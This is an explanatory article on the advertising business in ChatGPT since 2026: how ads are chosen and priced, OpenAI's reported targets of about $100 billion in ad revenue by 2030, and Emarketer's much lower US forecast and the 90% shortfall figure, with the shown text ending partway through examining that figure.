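# Emarketer's Forecast and OpenAI's Advertising Revenue Targets for ChatGPT

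## How advertising in ChatGPT works and how it began

ChatGPT, an AI assistant from the American company OpenAI, has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. The research firm Emarketer expects the entire US market for chatbot ads, including those on ChatGPT's rivals, to reach only $5.41 billion in 2030. In July, Adweek's *OpenAI's Ad Business Is on Pace to Miss Its Own Forecast* (2026) put the resulting shortfall at 90%. That figure covers only US revenue. Emarketer made no worldwide forecast for OpenAI, as Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's ad strategy faces a major reality check* points out.

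### Why OpenAI turned to ads

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. When OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, about 5% of its roughly 900 million weekly users had a subscription, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. By December, the share had grown to about 8%. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, among 1.2 billion weekly users.

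The other eleven still cost OpenAI money, because every answer uses computing power. Four days after the announcement, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) that the company had burned through about $8 billion in 2025 and seemed in desperate need of revenue. A possible stock market listing added to the pressure, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ads as part of a wider effort to find new sources of income before any listing.

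OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken against the idea. At a Harvard event in 2024, Altman said he "hate[d] ads", called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and described advertising as a "last resort". He argued that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service", whereas people who pay for ChatGPT know that no advertiser has paid to influence its answers. Altman later softened his position. In remarks collected by Search Engine Land, he praised Instagram's ads and guessed that OpenAI could probably build an ad product that benefited users, though he did not yet know what it would be.

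By January 2026 the explanation was simpler. Altman wrote on X that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it, in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, made the same case at Davos that week. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026), she argues that OpenAI wants its technology to benefit everyone, including people who cannot pay, and needs a strong business model to do that. Olson's explanation is closer to Friar's than it sounds, because a free product needs funding and OpenAI no longer had a reason not to get it from advertisers.

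### From a US pilot to 89 countries

OpenAI formally announced its plans for advertising on January 16 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post by the executive Fidji Simo. OpenAI also brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan with higher usage limits than the free version, to the United States. It said it would soon test ads there on the Free and Go plans, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise would remain ad-free. The audience for ads therefore includes paying Go subscribers as well as free users.

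The pilot began on February 9 with logged-in American adults. Early advertisers included Target, Ford, Adobe and the cleaning brand Mrs. Meyer's, according to PPC Land's *Emarketer says US AI ad spend hits 68bn by 2030* (2026). PPC Land puts the minimum commitment at $200,000 to $250,000, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026), citing Adweek, puts it at $200,000. Advertisers initially paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, but the price fell quickly over the following weeks.

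In a late March update to its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was encouraged. It reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said users rarely dismissed the ads, but it published no numbers for either.

The larger change came on May 5, when OpenAI opened a self-service website called Ads Manager to US businesses. A company could now register, add a payment method, set a budget, upload an ad and track the results without talking to a salesperson. OpenAI also removed the minimum spend, which it had already lowered to $50,000, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*. The same day, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced pay-per-click pricing. Big advertisers could still buy through agency groups such as Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, but OpenAI's own system continued to control which ad appeared where.

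OpenAI then extended ads to other countries, announcing pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March. By August 11, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI added 31 European countries later that month (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026), seven Asian markets in September (*ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*) and 26 more countries in October, for a total of 89. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Expansion abroad matters because almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to an estimate cited by The Decoder.

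Despite that growth, OpenAI still calls the product a beta. It warns in its *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers that delivery and spending can fluctuate as the system changes, and that there are no benchmarks yet for good performance.

### One ad, from question to payment

For example, a user on the Free plan might ask ChatGPT for help planning a potluck dinner, as in OpenAI's mock-up. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, explains most of what happens next.

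To see ads in ChatGPT, a user must be at least 18 and have an account in a country where ads run. OpenAI relies on the age the user has given and, where it can, on a prediction based on signs such as the usual hours of use and general topics of conversation. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory, carry no ads, and OpenAI places none near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

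ChatGPT writes the answer, and a separate system picks the ad. It compares the subject and apparent purpose of the conversation with what each advertiser has supplied: the ad's title and text, the web page it links to, hints about which conversations would suit it, and targeting choices such as location. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also use earlier chats, saved memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden.

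If several grocers have ads that fit, OpenAI ranks the ads by a mix of factors that includes relevance and bids, the amounts advertisers offer to pay. Search engines also rank ads partly by bid. OpenAI mentioned only relevance when it described this step in its February launch post.

The user sees the potluck tips and, below them, a card marked as sponsored. In the mock-up, the card advertises an enchilada kit from a fictional shop, Heirloom Groceries, and shows the price and cooking time. Only one card appears under an answer, though it may contain several images. (OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is done.) The user can hide the card, report it, look up why it appeared, or click it.

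The grocer's bill depends on how it buys the ad. Under the original arrangement, it pays each time the ad is shown, about six cents at the launch price, whether or not anyone clicks. If it pays by the click, it owes nothing until the user follows the link. PPC Land reports that by early June OpenAI had also let selected advertisers pay by the action, so the grocer would pay only when the user bought the kit. OpenAI's own posts talk more about "conversion optimization", in which the system favors showings that seem likely to lead to a purchase, a sign-up or whatever else the advertiser wants. This affects how ads are aimed and does not by itself mean that the advertiser pays only for those results. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by late August these outcome-based campaigns and pay-per-click campaigns together made up the majority.

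OpenAI needs data from the shop to find out whether a click led to a sale. The shop can place a small piece of tracking code, called a pixel, on its website, or send the data from its own servers through a connection called the Conversions API.

Advertisers also cap what they spend. A shop with a daily budget of $100 may pay up to $200 on a busy day but no more than $700 in a week. OpenAI says its conversion-optimized campaigns put better results ahead of spending the full budget, so its revenue from a campaign may well be less than the budget allows.

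### The rules on answers and private conversations

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter them. By default, the chat model has no access to the ad shown beneath its response, so a user who wants to discuss an ad has to share it with ChatGPT through a menu.

OpenAI's other promise is that conversations stay private from advertisers, though OpenAI itself uses the conversation to choose the ad. It does not share the chat with the advertiser, or the user's chat history, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. The advertiser receives totals, such as the number of views and clicks. If a user chooses to message a business through its ad, the business sees those messages and nothing else from the chat.

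With personalization turned off, ChatGPT still shows ads but chooses them using only the current conversation and basic facts such as language and general location. Users can avoid ads by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by staying on the Free plan and accepting fewer messages and the loss of tools such as image generation. Go subscribers must switch back to Free to use the second option.

All of this is OpenAI's own account of its system, and some details have since changed. The pilot covered only logged-in adults, but the later help page also allows ads for people who are not logged in, provided the ads suit all ages. Besides making privacy commitments, OpenAI said in its January principles that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue. If the company keeps to those rules, it gives up some of the usual ways of showing more ads.

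### The vocabulary of the trade

Discussions of the revenue figures use a few advertising terms. The $60 price and the six-week figure in the table are real, and the other prices and quantities are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | One showing of one ad to one user | A person who sees the same ad under three answers accounts for three impressions |
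| CPM | The price an advertiser pays for a thousand impressions | At $60, a budget of $200,000 buys about 3.3 million impressions |
| CPC | Pricing per click | At $3 a click, 500 clicks cost $1,500, however many people saw the ad |
| CPA | Pricing per action, such as a purchase or sign-up | At $20 a sign-up, 30 sign-ups cost $600, however many people clicked |
| Ad load | How many ads a service shows for a given amount of use | A chatbot that shows 5 ads in every 100 answers has a load of 5% |
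| Annualized run rate | Revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to twelve months | About $11.5 million in six weeks gives a run rate of $100 million |

Prices under the different ways of paying can be converted into one another. If one viewer in a hundred clicks and each click costs $3, a thousand impressions bring in $30, an effective CPM of $30. Revenue also depends on ad load. At a load of 5%, a million answers produce 50,000 impressions, which bring in $1,500 at a CPM of $30.

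Run rates cause the most confusion. In late March, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch, which PPC Land correctly converts to roughly $11.5 million in actual revenue. In May, Axios reported that OpenAI had made more than $100 million in those six weeks, about nine times too much. Run rates also depend on the period used to calculate them. The latest figure, $3 billion, comes from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) and follows the Cyber Monday shopping peak, which is not typical of the year.

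### Who Emarketer is

Emarketer (styled EMARKETER) is a research firm that publishes forecasts and analysis of digital advertising and online retail. Its main customers are companies that want to know where advertising money is going. On the website that carries its *FAQ on ChatGPT Advertising* (2026), the firm offers a subscription product called PRO+ and an advisory service, and says its research helps customers size markets and allocate budgets. Some of its articles, including *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reshape digital playbook with view-based pricing*, are part of briefings for subscribers.

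The firm also sells advertising and sponsorship, some of it to companies in the industry it covers. Seedtag sponsored Emarketer's podcast episode *ChatGPT With a Side of Ads*, which was recorded three days before the pilot began. Seedtag is an advertising technology company that places ads according to context, so it plausibly competes with ChatGPT for some of the same budgets. There is no sign that Seedtag or any other sponsor influenced the forecast. The forecast's author, Nate Elliott, joined Emarketer in August 2025 as principal analyst for AI in marketing and commerce. He had previously spent nearly nine years running a research consultancy whose clients included LinkedIn and the IAB, the online advertising industry's trade body.

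## OpenAI's revenue targets and the case for them

OpenAI presented its advertising revenue targets to investors, and they are known publicly through press reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on April 9, cites one source familiar with the presentations for targets of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The projections assume that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030.

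Reuters ran the same figures that day but took them from Axios, so its story isn't separate confirmation. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to the version on Zawya. The Information is better support because it reported on OpenAI's forecasts itself. Its figures differ slightly: $2.4 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030. The gaps are small enough to come from rounding, and the Axios and Information reports together leave little doubt that OpenAI showed investors these projections.

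### A worldwide target that depends on its last year

Emarketer's forecast covers only the United States, so comparing it with OpenAI's $2.5 billion target for 2026 requires knowing whether that target is for US or worldwide revenue. PPC Land's article on the forecast calls the $2.5 billion US ad revenue. Neither Axios nor Reuters does, and Axios describes the later targets as a share of the global ad market. An earlier PPC Land article, on a version of the projections from the bank Barclays, also describes them as global. In that version, about 700 million people are eligible to see ads in 2026, roughly twice the US population, so the figure has to be worldwide. Ads were running only in the US when the targets came out, which may explain the confusion.

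To meet the targets, revenue would have to multiply by 4.4 in 2027, 2.3 in 2028, 2.1 in 2029 and 1.9 in 2030, a fortyfold increase in four years. The growth rate falls each year, but the amount added rises, and $47 billion of the $100 billion is added in the final year. A delay would therefore greatly reduce 2030 revenue. If the business followed the same path a year late, it would earn $53 billion in 2030, and if it ran two years late, it would earn $25 billion.

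Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott thinks even the general shape of OpenAI's plan is wrong. In *AI Assistants That Sell You Things On The Side*, a May 1 Emarketer podcast episode, he called the plan "wildly unrealistic" and said Google had needed two decades to reach $100 billion.

### One forecast under several names

Several well-known firms have published forecasts that match OpenAI's figure, but these almost certainly aren't independent of it, so they support it less than independent estimates would. Barclays projected $2.4 billion in ChatGPT ad revenue for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030 in an April 14 research note. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* credits the research firm Enders Analysis with a forecast of about $25 billion within two years, $53 billion in 2029 and $102 billion in 2030.

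Four days before the Barclays note, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026) summarized OpenAI's internal forecasts. The company expected ad revenue per user to rise from $3.50 in 2026 to $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, when ads would supply 36% of its total revenue. The Barclays table, as PPC Land describes it, has $3.50, $12, $60 and 36%. An analyst working alone might land near OpenAI's total, but would be very unlikely to also match its revenue per user in three years and a percentage that depends on its forecast for every other product it sells.

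The Enders figures have the same problem, since Enders probably just charted OpenAI's own projection. They match the Axios figures for 2028 and 2029 and The Information's figure for 2030, and Digiday introduces them straight after OpenAI's projection.

Digiday also says that Emarketer expects ChatGPT's annual revenue per user to reach $60 by 2030, but that number comes from the Barclays table, which Emarketer had republished. Emarketer's own forecast is far lower. The $102 billion is a single figure from OpenAI, even when it appears under any of these other names.

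Barclays seems to have broken down the total by query, meaning each message a user sends. The breakdown shows what would have to be true for OpenAI to meet the target.

### What $100 billion means per user

Dividing $100 billion by 2.75 billion weekly users gives about $36 per user. OpenAI's figure of nearly $60 is higher because it covers fewer people. In the Barclays table, 1.7 billion users are eligible to see ads in 2030, and $60 from each of them makes $102 billion. The remaining users presumably include subscribers to ad-free plans, children and people in countries without ads.

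| Year | Target (Axios) | Growth on previous year | Users eligible for ads (Barclays) | Revenue per eligible user (Barclays) | Revenue per query (Barclays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | 0.7 billion | $3.50 | 0.2 cents |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times | about 0.9 billion | $12 | 0.8 cents |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times | about 1.25 billion | $20 | 1.4 cents |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times | about 1.5 billion | $35 | 2.4 cents |
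| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times | 1.7 billion | $60 | 4.1 cents |

(The user numbers for 2027 to 2029 are the targets divided by revenue per user.)

Most of the growth has to come from earning more per user. Under the targets, the audience for ads grows about 2.4 times between 2026 and 2030, while revenue per user grows about 17 times. OpenAI could therefore reach its user target and still fall far short of its revenue target.

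OpenAI's target requires $60 a year per user, which is about what Meta earns now, according to Shopifreaks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030* cites Reuters' figures for 2025 ad revenue, which were $196.18 billion for Meta and $294.69 billion for Google. At $60 each, Meta's total corresponds to about 3.3 billion people, so OpenAI is aiming to match Meta's revenue per user with an audience about half the size. The best argument for the target is probably that an ad business already earns this much per user. However, Meta fills long feeds with ads, whereas the Barclays table lists only four ChatGPT queries per user per day. At 1,460 queries a year, OpenAI would have to earn an average of 4.1 cents per query, including queries that carry no ads.

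Barclays compares ChatGPT with Google by revenue per query. Google's search business earned roughly $224 billion in 2025 from 5.25 trillion queries, or 4.3 cents each. ChatGPT would earn 6% of that amount per query in 2026 and 96% by 2030.

The percentage in Barclays' model compares ChatGPT's revenue per query in 2030 with Google's in 2025, so later increases at Google don't raise the target. If Google were earning six cents a query by 2030, ChatGPT would still need only 4.1 cents. PPC Land says the most contested part of the model is an assumption that Google won't raise its revenue per query much in the meantime, which Steven Plimmer, a marketer it quotes, considers "desperately unlikely". The model doesn't need that assumption, and higher prices at Google would, if anything, suggest that advertisers are willing to pay more.

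A better reason to worry about the 4.1 cents is that it is an average over everything people ask ChatGPT, including requests to fix code or rewrite an email. Google's average also includes many searches with little value to advertisers, so to meet the target, ChatGPT's conversations would have to be about as valuable to advertisers as Google's searches are. Another marketer quoted by PPC Land, Martin Grosse, asked whether OpenAI was planning "a wall of ads" or higher prices per click, and the target would require at least one of these.

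### Reaching 2.75 billion people

*The Actual Bull Case for OpenAI's Ad Growth*, a piece in an ad industry newsletter, is bullish on ads in AI but calls the user projection "delusional". ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in April and would have to triple that in four years, whereas Facebook took 13 years to reach two billion monthly users.

That seems too harsh now. ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, according to Sacra. Reaching 2.75 billion by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 22% a year, and ChatGPT has grown faster than that in 2026. The target is still ambitious, because growth usually slows as a product runs out of new people to reach, and 2.75 billion is about a third of the world's population. But the target for revenue per user is much more ambitious. If the audience stopped growing today, OpenAI would need about $83 from each weekly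 user to make $100 billion.

Ad revenue also depends on how much each person uses ChatGPT, and the early data were unfavorable. Digiday cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 minutes on March 2 to 20.6 minutes on May 11. Among the heaviest tenth of users, it fell 14.5%. Digiday doesn't blame the ads, and people can spend less time in an app while sending just as many messages. But in the Barclays table, use stays at four queries a day for five years, and a lasting decline would leave OpenAI with fewer places to put ads.

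### Why advertisers might pay that much

OpenAI's argument is that people tell ChatGPT what they want. In its August post, it says users describe what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and the constraints they face. Axios similarly explains that Google and Meta know some of what their users want and infer the rest, while people often tell a chatbot directly. Someone planning a renovation might type three words into a search engine, but tell ChatGPT the size of the kitchen, the budget and the date the builder arrives. A kitchen company should be willing to pay more for an ad in that conversation, because it would waste less money on people who were never going to buy.

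Criteo, an advertising technology company, has provided some evidence for this. It reported that visitors sent by chatbots converted at 1.5 times the rate of visitors from other referral sources, according to PPC Land, which warns that this is a single data point from an early pilot. Criteo was also OpenAI's first ad technology partner and has an interest in the result. The figure covers visitors from chatbots in general, who may not behave like people who click on an ad.

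The timing of the ads also fits the argument. The host of Emarketer's podcast cited data from the analytics firm Similarweb, as reported by The Economist. Nearly 99% of the ads in Google AI Mode, the search engine's chat mode, appeared after the user's first query. In ChatGPT, less than half came with the first response and nearly a third came after the tenth turn, when the user has usually said much more. Similarweb's Harel Amir called this a new category of advertising, but Elliott said the ads look much like ordinary search ads and that OpenAI will soon be putting them in every turn if it wants $100 billion.

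OpenAI also claims that people discover products, compare them and decide what to buy in a single conversation. If so, it can sell both ads that introduce a brand and ads that prompt a purchase, and advertisers often pay for the two from different budgets. The purchase usually still happens on the shop's own website, but PYMNTS reported in April that OpenAI was also taking a commission on purchases made inside the chat. That month, OpenAI began working with the ad technology firm Smartly on ads that open a separate window where the user can talk to a shopping agent.

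Advertisers did not at first treat ChatGPT as a place where people buy things. In the Similarweb data from the spring, before OpenAI opened Ads Manager to smaller businesses, 81% of the ads were meant to build a brand rather than get a click. The later shift to pay-per-click and outcome-based campaigns fits OpenAI's argument, but it doesn't show that the ads produce sales.

The size of ChatGPT's audience also helps OpenAI's case, but only if people stay once the ads arrive. A Forrester survey mentioned on the podcast suggests they will. In it, 83% of online adults said they would keep using free AI tools that carried ads, and only 6% said they would switch to a paid version without them. An Ipsos survey found that 63% of consumers agree that ads reduce their trust in AI answers. The two findings can both be true, since people put up with ads on plenty of services they don't especially trust.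 Elliott thinks the revenue target is absurd, but he agrees with OpenAI on this point, saying he could not think of any medium whose largest players carry no ads.

The last argument for the targets is that the product is new. Revenue per user is low partly because OpenAI has had little time to build what Google and Meta already have. In its August post, OpenAI lists product feeds, custom audiences, geographic targeting and more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and promises new formats and more markets. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, OpenAI called itself an advertising business and asked media planners to treat ChatGPT as a gatekeeper on a par with Google and Meta, according to Digital Applied's *OpenAI at Cannes* (2026). John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, found this familiar, but he concludes in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google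 and Facebook Growth* (2026) that OpenAI isn't repeating Google's story, though it clearly hopes to.

Better tools tend to raise revenue because they help advertisers find buyers and measure sales. But PPC Land argues that they can't by themselves create the competition among advertisers that pushes up prices. In May, Elliott complained that OpenAI wasn't learning what worked, because it was expanding at full speed with one ad format in one position instead of trying different formats and positions.

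OpenAI has published little evidence that the ads pay off. The August post mentions one online retailer whose sales from ChatGPT ads over 28 days were three times what it spent on them, and one technology partner that found more than 80% of its ad traffic came from new customers. OpenAI picked both examples and gives no averages.

### What other forecasters expected

Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, wrote in January that "several billion dollars" in 2026 and "$25B+ by 2030" seemed a reasonable path for OpenAI's ad revenue. Windows Central's *Watch out, Google* reports the 2030 figure as "up to $25 billion", although Mahaney gave it as a minimum. According to Briefly's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*, Mahaney based the estimate on ChatGPT's likely audience by 2030, the current size of the market and the record of other platforms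 that sell ads to people who are ready to buy. He also thought that ads people could talk to about a purchase might take valuable queries away from Google.

Mahaney's estimate falls in the middle. It puts ChatGPT's ad revenue in 2030 at a quarter of OpenAI's target or somewhat more, which is still several times Emarketer's forecast for the whole US chatbot market. It equals OpenAI's target for 2028, so someone who accepts most of OpenAI's argument but expects everything to take two years longer would reach about the same figure.

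Guideline, which tracks ad spending, gave a slightly lower estimate. Its chief insights officer, Sean Wright, compared ChatGPT with the early growth of Hulu, Meta and TikTok. In MediaPost's *Benchmarking The Chatbot Ad Market*, Wright estimates ad revenue of $4.9 billion for the first year, cuts that to $3.4 billion to allow time to set up a sales operation, and expects between $10 billion and nearly $20 billion in five years. Wright admits that the five-year figure is more of a "futurist" scenario than an economic model. It also isn't fully independent, because OpenAI's estimates were among the inputs.

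Both forecasts date from January, before ChatGPT had shown an ad to the public. Guideline's figure for 2026 is higher than OpenAI's target, and Mahaney's "several billion" probably is too, but both forecasts for 2030 are far below OpenAI's target. OpenAI is unusually optimistic about how long such rapid growth will continue, but not about how its ad business will start.

By spring there was some real revenue to work from. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* estimates what the early pilot would earn if it were extended to every free user in the world, allowing for large differences between countries in ad revenue per user. The result, described as napkin math, is just over $1 billion a year, or about a hundredth of the 2030 target. Even that assumes that advertisers would keep paying around $60 per thousand impressions with far more ads on offer, which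 Mobile Dev Memo says they almost certainly wouldn't. The rest has to come from more users, more ads and ads that work much better.

The highest figure comes from the securities team at New Street Research, which in July described a way for ChatGPT to pass $100 billion in ad revenue in less than four years. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) calls the projection "remarkably bullish" and describes it as the last in a series of scenarios for OpenAI's ads. New Street deserves more attention than Barclays or Enders because there is no sign that it was passing on OpenAI's numbers. But a scenario only describes what would follow if certain things happened, so it is weaker support for the target than a forecast would be.

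### How much OpenAI is counting on ads

OpenAI expects its total revenue to exceed $280 billion in 2030, as Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026), and plans to spend about $600 billion by then. The Information puts the revenue figure at $284 billion, up from $13 billion in 2025. Ads would supply $102 billion of that, or 36%, compared with 8% in 2026. OpenAI describes advertising as "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions, business products and fees from developers.

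In January, The Information described an earlier, smaller projection in which OpenAI would make a total of $110 billion through 2030 from users who don't pay, presumably including shopping revenue as well as ads. At about that time, Guideline was assuming that ads would bring in 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The yearly targets that Axios reported in April add up to $191.5 billion, about 74% more than the earlier total. OpenAI seems to have raised its expectations by that much with, at most, a couple of months of ad sales to go on.

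This is a good reason not to treat the 2030 figure as precise. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, suggested that OpenAI stop giving investors such long-range forecasts because they are hard to take seriously. He recalled that the investor Jim Chanos, a well-known skeptic, had wondered in February whether the company's projections were "just guesses". OpenAI also had a strong incentive to show investors an optimistic forecast. Axios notes that it was trying to convince them, including potential backers of a stock market listing, that it has several sources of income that can grow along with its spending on computing power.

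If OpenAI met its other targets but earned only Mahaney's $25 billion from ads, its revenue in 2030 would be about $207 billion, 27% less than the $284 billion its spending plans assume.

OpenAI's other targets also appear at risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so even the full $2.5 billion in ad revenue could not have made much difference in 2026. A spokesperson told Forlini that the ad business is "scaling rapidly". At its latest run rate of $3 billion, it accounts for about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

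## Emarketer's forecast and what the 90% shortfall measures

Emarketer published its forecast on June 4, eight weeks after Axios reported OpenAI's targets. In *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, Elliott (2026) expects US spending on ads in and around AI to reach $68.25 billion in 2030. PPC Land reports that the forecast for 2026 is $32.03 billion, which implies growth of about 21% a year. In the forecast's subtitle, Elliott predicts that OpenAI will fall far short of $100 billion.

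Elliott is therefore optimistic about AI advertising but pessimistic about ChatGPT's part in it. These views are consistent because Emarketer counts many things as AI advertising, and most of them are on Google.

### Three kinds of AI advertising

Emarketer sorts AI ads by where they appear. Suppose someone wants to buy a tent.

Someone who types "family tent" into Google may see an AI Overview, a short AI-written summary, with ordinary search ads above or below it. Those ads are AI search-adjacent advertising. Emarketer's (2026) definition also includes ads beside Bing's AI summaries but excludes search ads on pages with no AI-generated content.

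They might instead open AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, and ask which tents are light enough to carry. An ad in that conversation counts as AI conversational search advertising. Emarketer's category also covers Bing Copilot Search, and it includes sponsored answers as well as separate ads.

A sponsored card under a ChatGPT answer is chatbot advertising. Emarketer names ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus as examples.

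| Category | Example | US spending, 2026 | Share of 2026 total | US spending, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search-adjacent | A search ad beside a Google AI Overview | $26.42 billion | 82% | more than $34.1 billion |
| AI conversational search | An ad inside Google AI Mode | about $4.65 billion | 15% | less than $28.7 billion |
| Chatbot | A sponsored card under a ChatGPT answer | $0.96 billion | 3% | $5.41 billion |
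| Total | | $32.03 billion | 100% | $68.25 billion |

The 2026 figures for search-adjacent and chatbot ads come from Emarketer's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search*. Subtracting them from the total leaves about $4.65 billion for conversational search. The limits for 2030 follow from PPC Land's report that search-adjacent ads will still make up the majority that year.

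Much of the $32.03 billion may not be new money. Emarketer expects search-adjacent spending to rise 152% this year, but a camping shop that has bought the same Google ad for ten years enters this category as soon as Google puts an AI summary on the page. The shop may pay what it always paid. PPC Land describes the total as genuine AI-adjacent inventory, which is right by Emarketer's definition, but that doesn't mean advertisers are spending $32 billion because they want AI placements. The chatbot figure is small partly because chatbots are the only category in which nearly every ad appears somewhere that had no ads a few years ago.

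Emarketer still expects spending on chatbot ads to grow quickly. It forecasts a 1,641.1% rise in 2026, which implies a market of only about $55 million in 2025, before ChatGPT carried any ads. It then expects growth to slow but stay in double digits through 2030. That growth averages about 54% a year, and the chatbot share of AI advertising rises from 3% to about 8%.

Double-digit growth means that spending grows by less than 100% a year, so the US chatbot ad market would be below $1.92 billion in 2027. OpenAI's worldwide target for that year is $11 billion. Because the gap is already wide in 2027, that year's revenue should be strong evidence of whether Emarketer or OpenAI is closer.

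### Why Elliott expects so little from chatbots

Elliott's case rests on how many ads chatbots can show, what advertisers will pay for them and where people will use AI.

He thinks chatbots can't show ads as densely as search engines do. According to PPC Land's account of his argument, chatbots would have to put a paid placement in nearly every commercial response just to earn what Emarketer forecasts. A commercial response is presumably an answer to someone who might buy something, such as the person looking for a tent.

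Elliott also expects ads to get cheaper. ChatGPT ads launched at a CPM of $60, which Emarketer expects to fall to roughly $15 by 2030.

Finally, Elliott expects most consumer use of AI to happen on Google Search and Google's other AI tools. Emarketer's *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* (2026) predicts that Google will overtake ChatGPT in AI users next year, because Google can add AI to a search engine that people already use. It also finds that ChatGPT's users are more engaged. Elliott adds that AI users do more searches than non-users, and he expects revenue from traditional search ads to keep growing through 2030.

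All of this rests on a view of why search ads worked. On LinkedIn, Elliott wrote that people using search engines "were already in commercial retrieval mode", so ads appeared next to something they had said they wanted. Many people use ChatGPT to debug code or draft an email, and ads are less useful to them.

These reasons compound because ad revenue is use times ad load times price. If all three came out at half of what OpenAI expects, revenue would be an eighth of the target, a shortfall of 87.5%. Elliott can therefore forecast a shortfall close to 90% without taking an extreme view on any of the three. But if his estimates are each moderately too low, revenue would be well above his forecast.

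On Emarketer's podcast in May, while he was still working on the new figures, Elliott gave a longer list of conditions. More people would have to use chatbots, more of those people would have to choose ChatGPT, and their conversations would have to get longer. Enough of them would have to stay on the free plan or the cheapest paid one, because only those users see ads. OpenAI would also have to build advertising technology it lacked and launch in 200 countries, up from one by his count. The last condition looks easier to meet now that ads run in 89 countries, though opening a market is much easier than earning a lot from it.

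Emarketer's published method is fairly general. It draws on economic conditions, the history of the advertising market, the growth of each medium relative to others, revenues reported by large ad sellers, other firms' estimates, data on how people use media and devices, and interviews with executives at agencies, brands and publishers. These sources provide a lot of evidence about television or search, but for chatbots in May 2026 they covered only about three months of ads in ChatGPT and a tiny market the year before. The $5.41 billion forecast must therefore depend heavily on Elliott's judgment about ad load, price and use, and its two decimal places imply more precision than anyone can have.

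### How a June forecast became a July story

The comparison with OpenAI's target was public for more than a month before it became news. It appeared in the subtitle on June 4. On June 9, Elliott posted on LinkedIn that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to collect about $50 billion in US ad revenue in 2030, while Emarketer thought "their entire addressable market will be 1/10th that". PPC Land covered both the forecast and the post.

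Adweek covered the story on July 13 and described the one-tenth figure as a 90% miss. Its summary compared OpenAI's $100 billion target with a "ceiling" of $5.41 billion for all chatbot ads.

Emarketer published *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI's 2030 target* four days later. It opens with OpenAI's projection of $100 billion, then says Emarketer's estimates suggest that OpenAI's US revenues "will fall roughly 90% short of that target". In the next sentence, Emarketer acknowledges that its figure covers only the US, which it describes as OpenAI's largest market.

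Several other outlets followed within days. Emarketer had no new estimate of the market in July, and the tables behind the forecast date from May and June. The percentage was new, and although it made the forecast much easier to put in a headline, it also made the forecast much harder to interpret.

### Where the 90% comes from

Emarketer's sentence can't be right as written. If ChatGPT's US revenue fell 90% short of $100 billion, it would be $10 billion, almost twice the $5.41 billion Emarketer expects all chatbots in the country to earn. That $5.41 billion is 94.6% below $100 billion, and it would be odd to round that to 90%.

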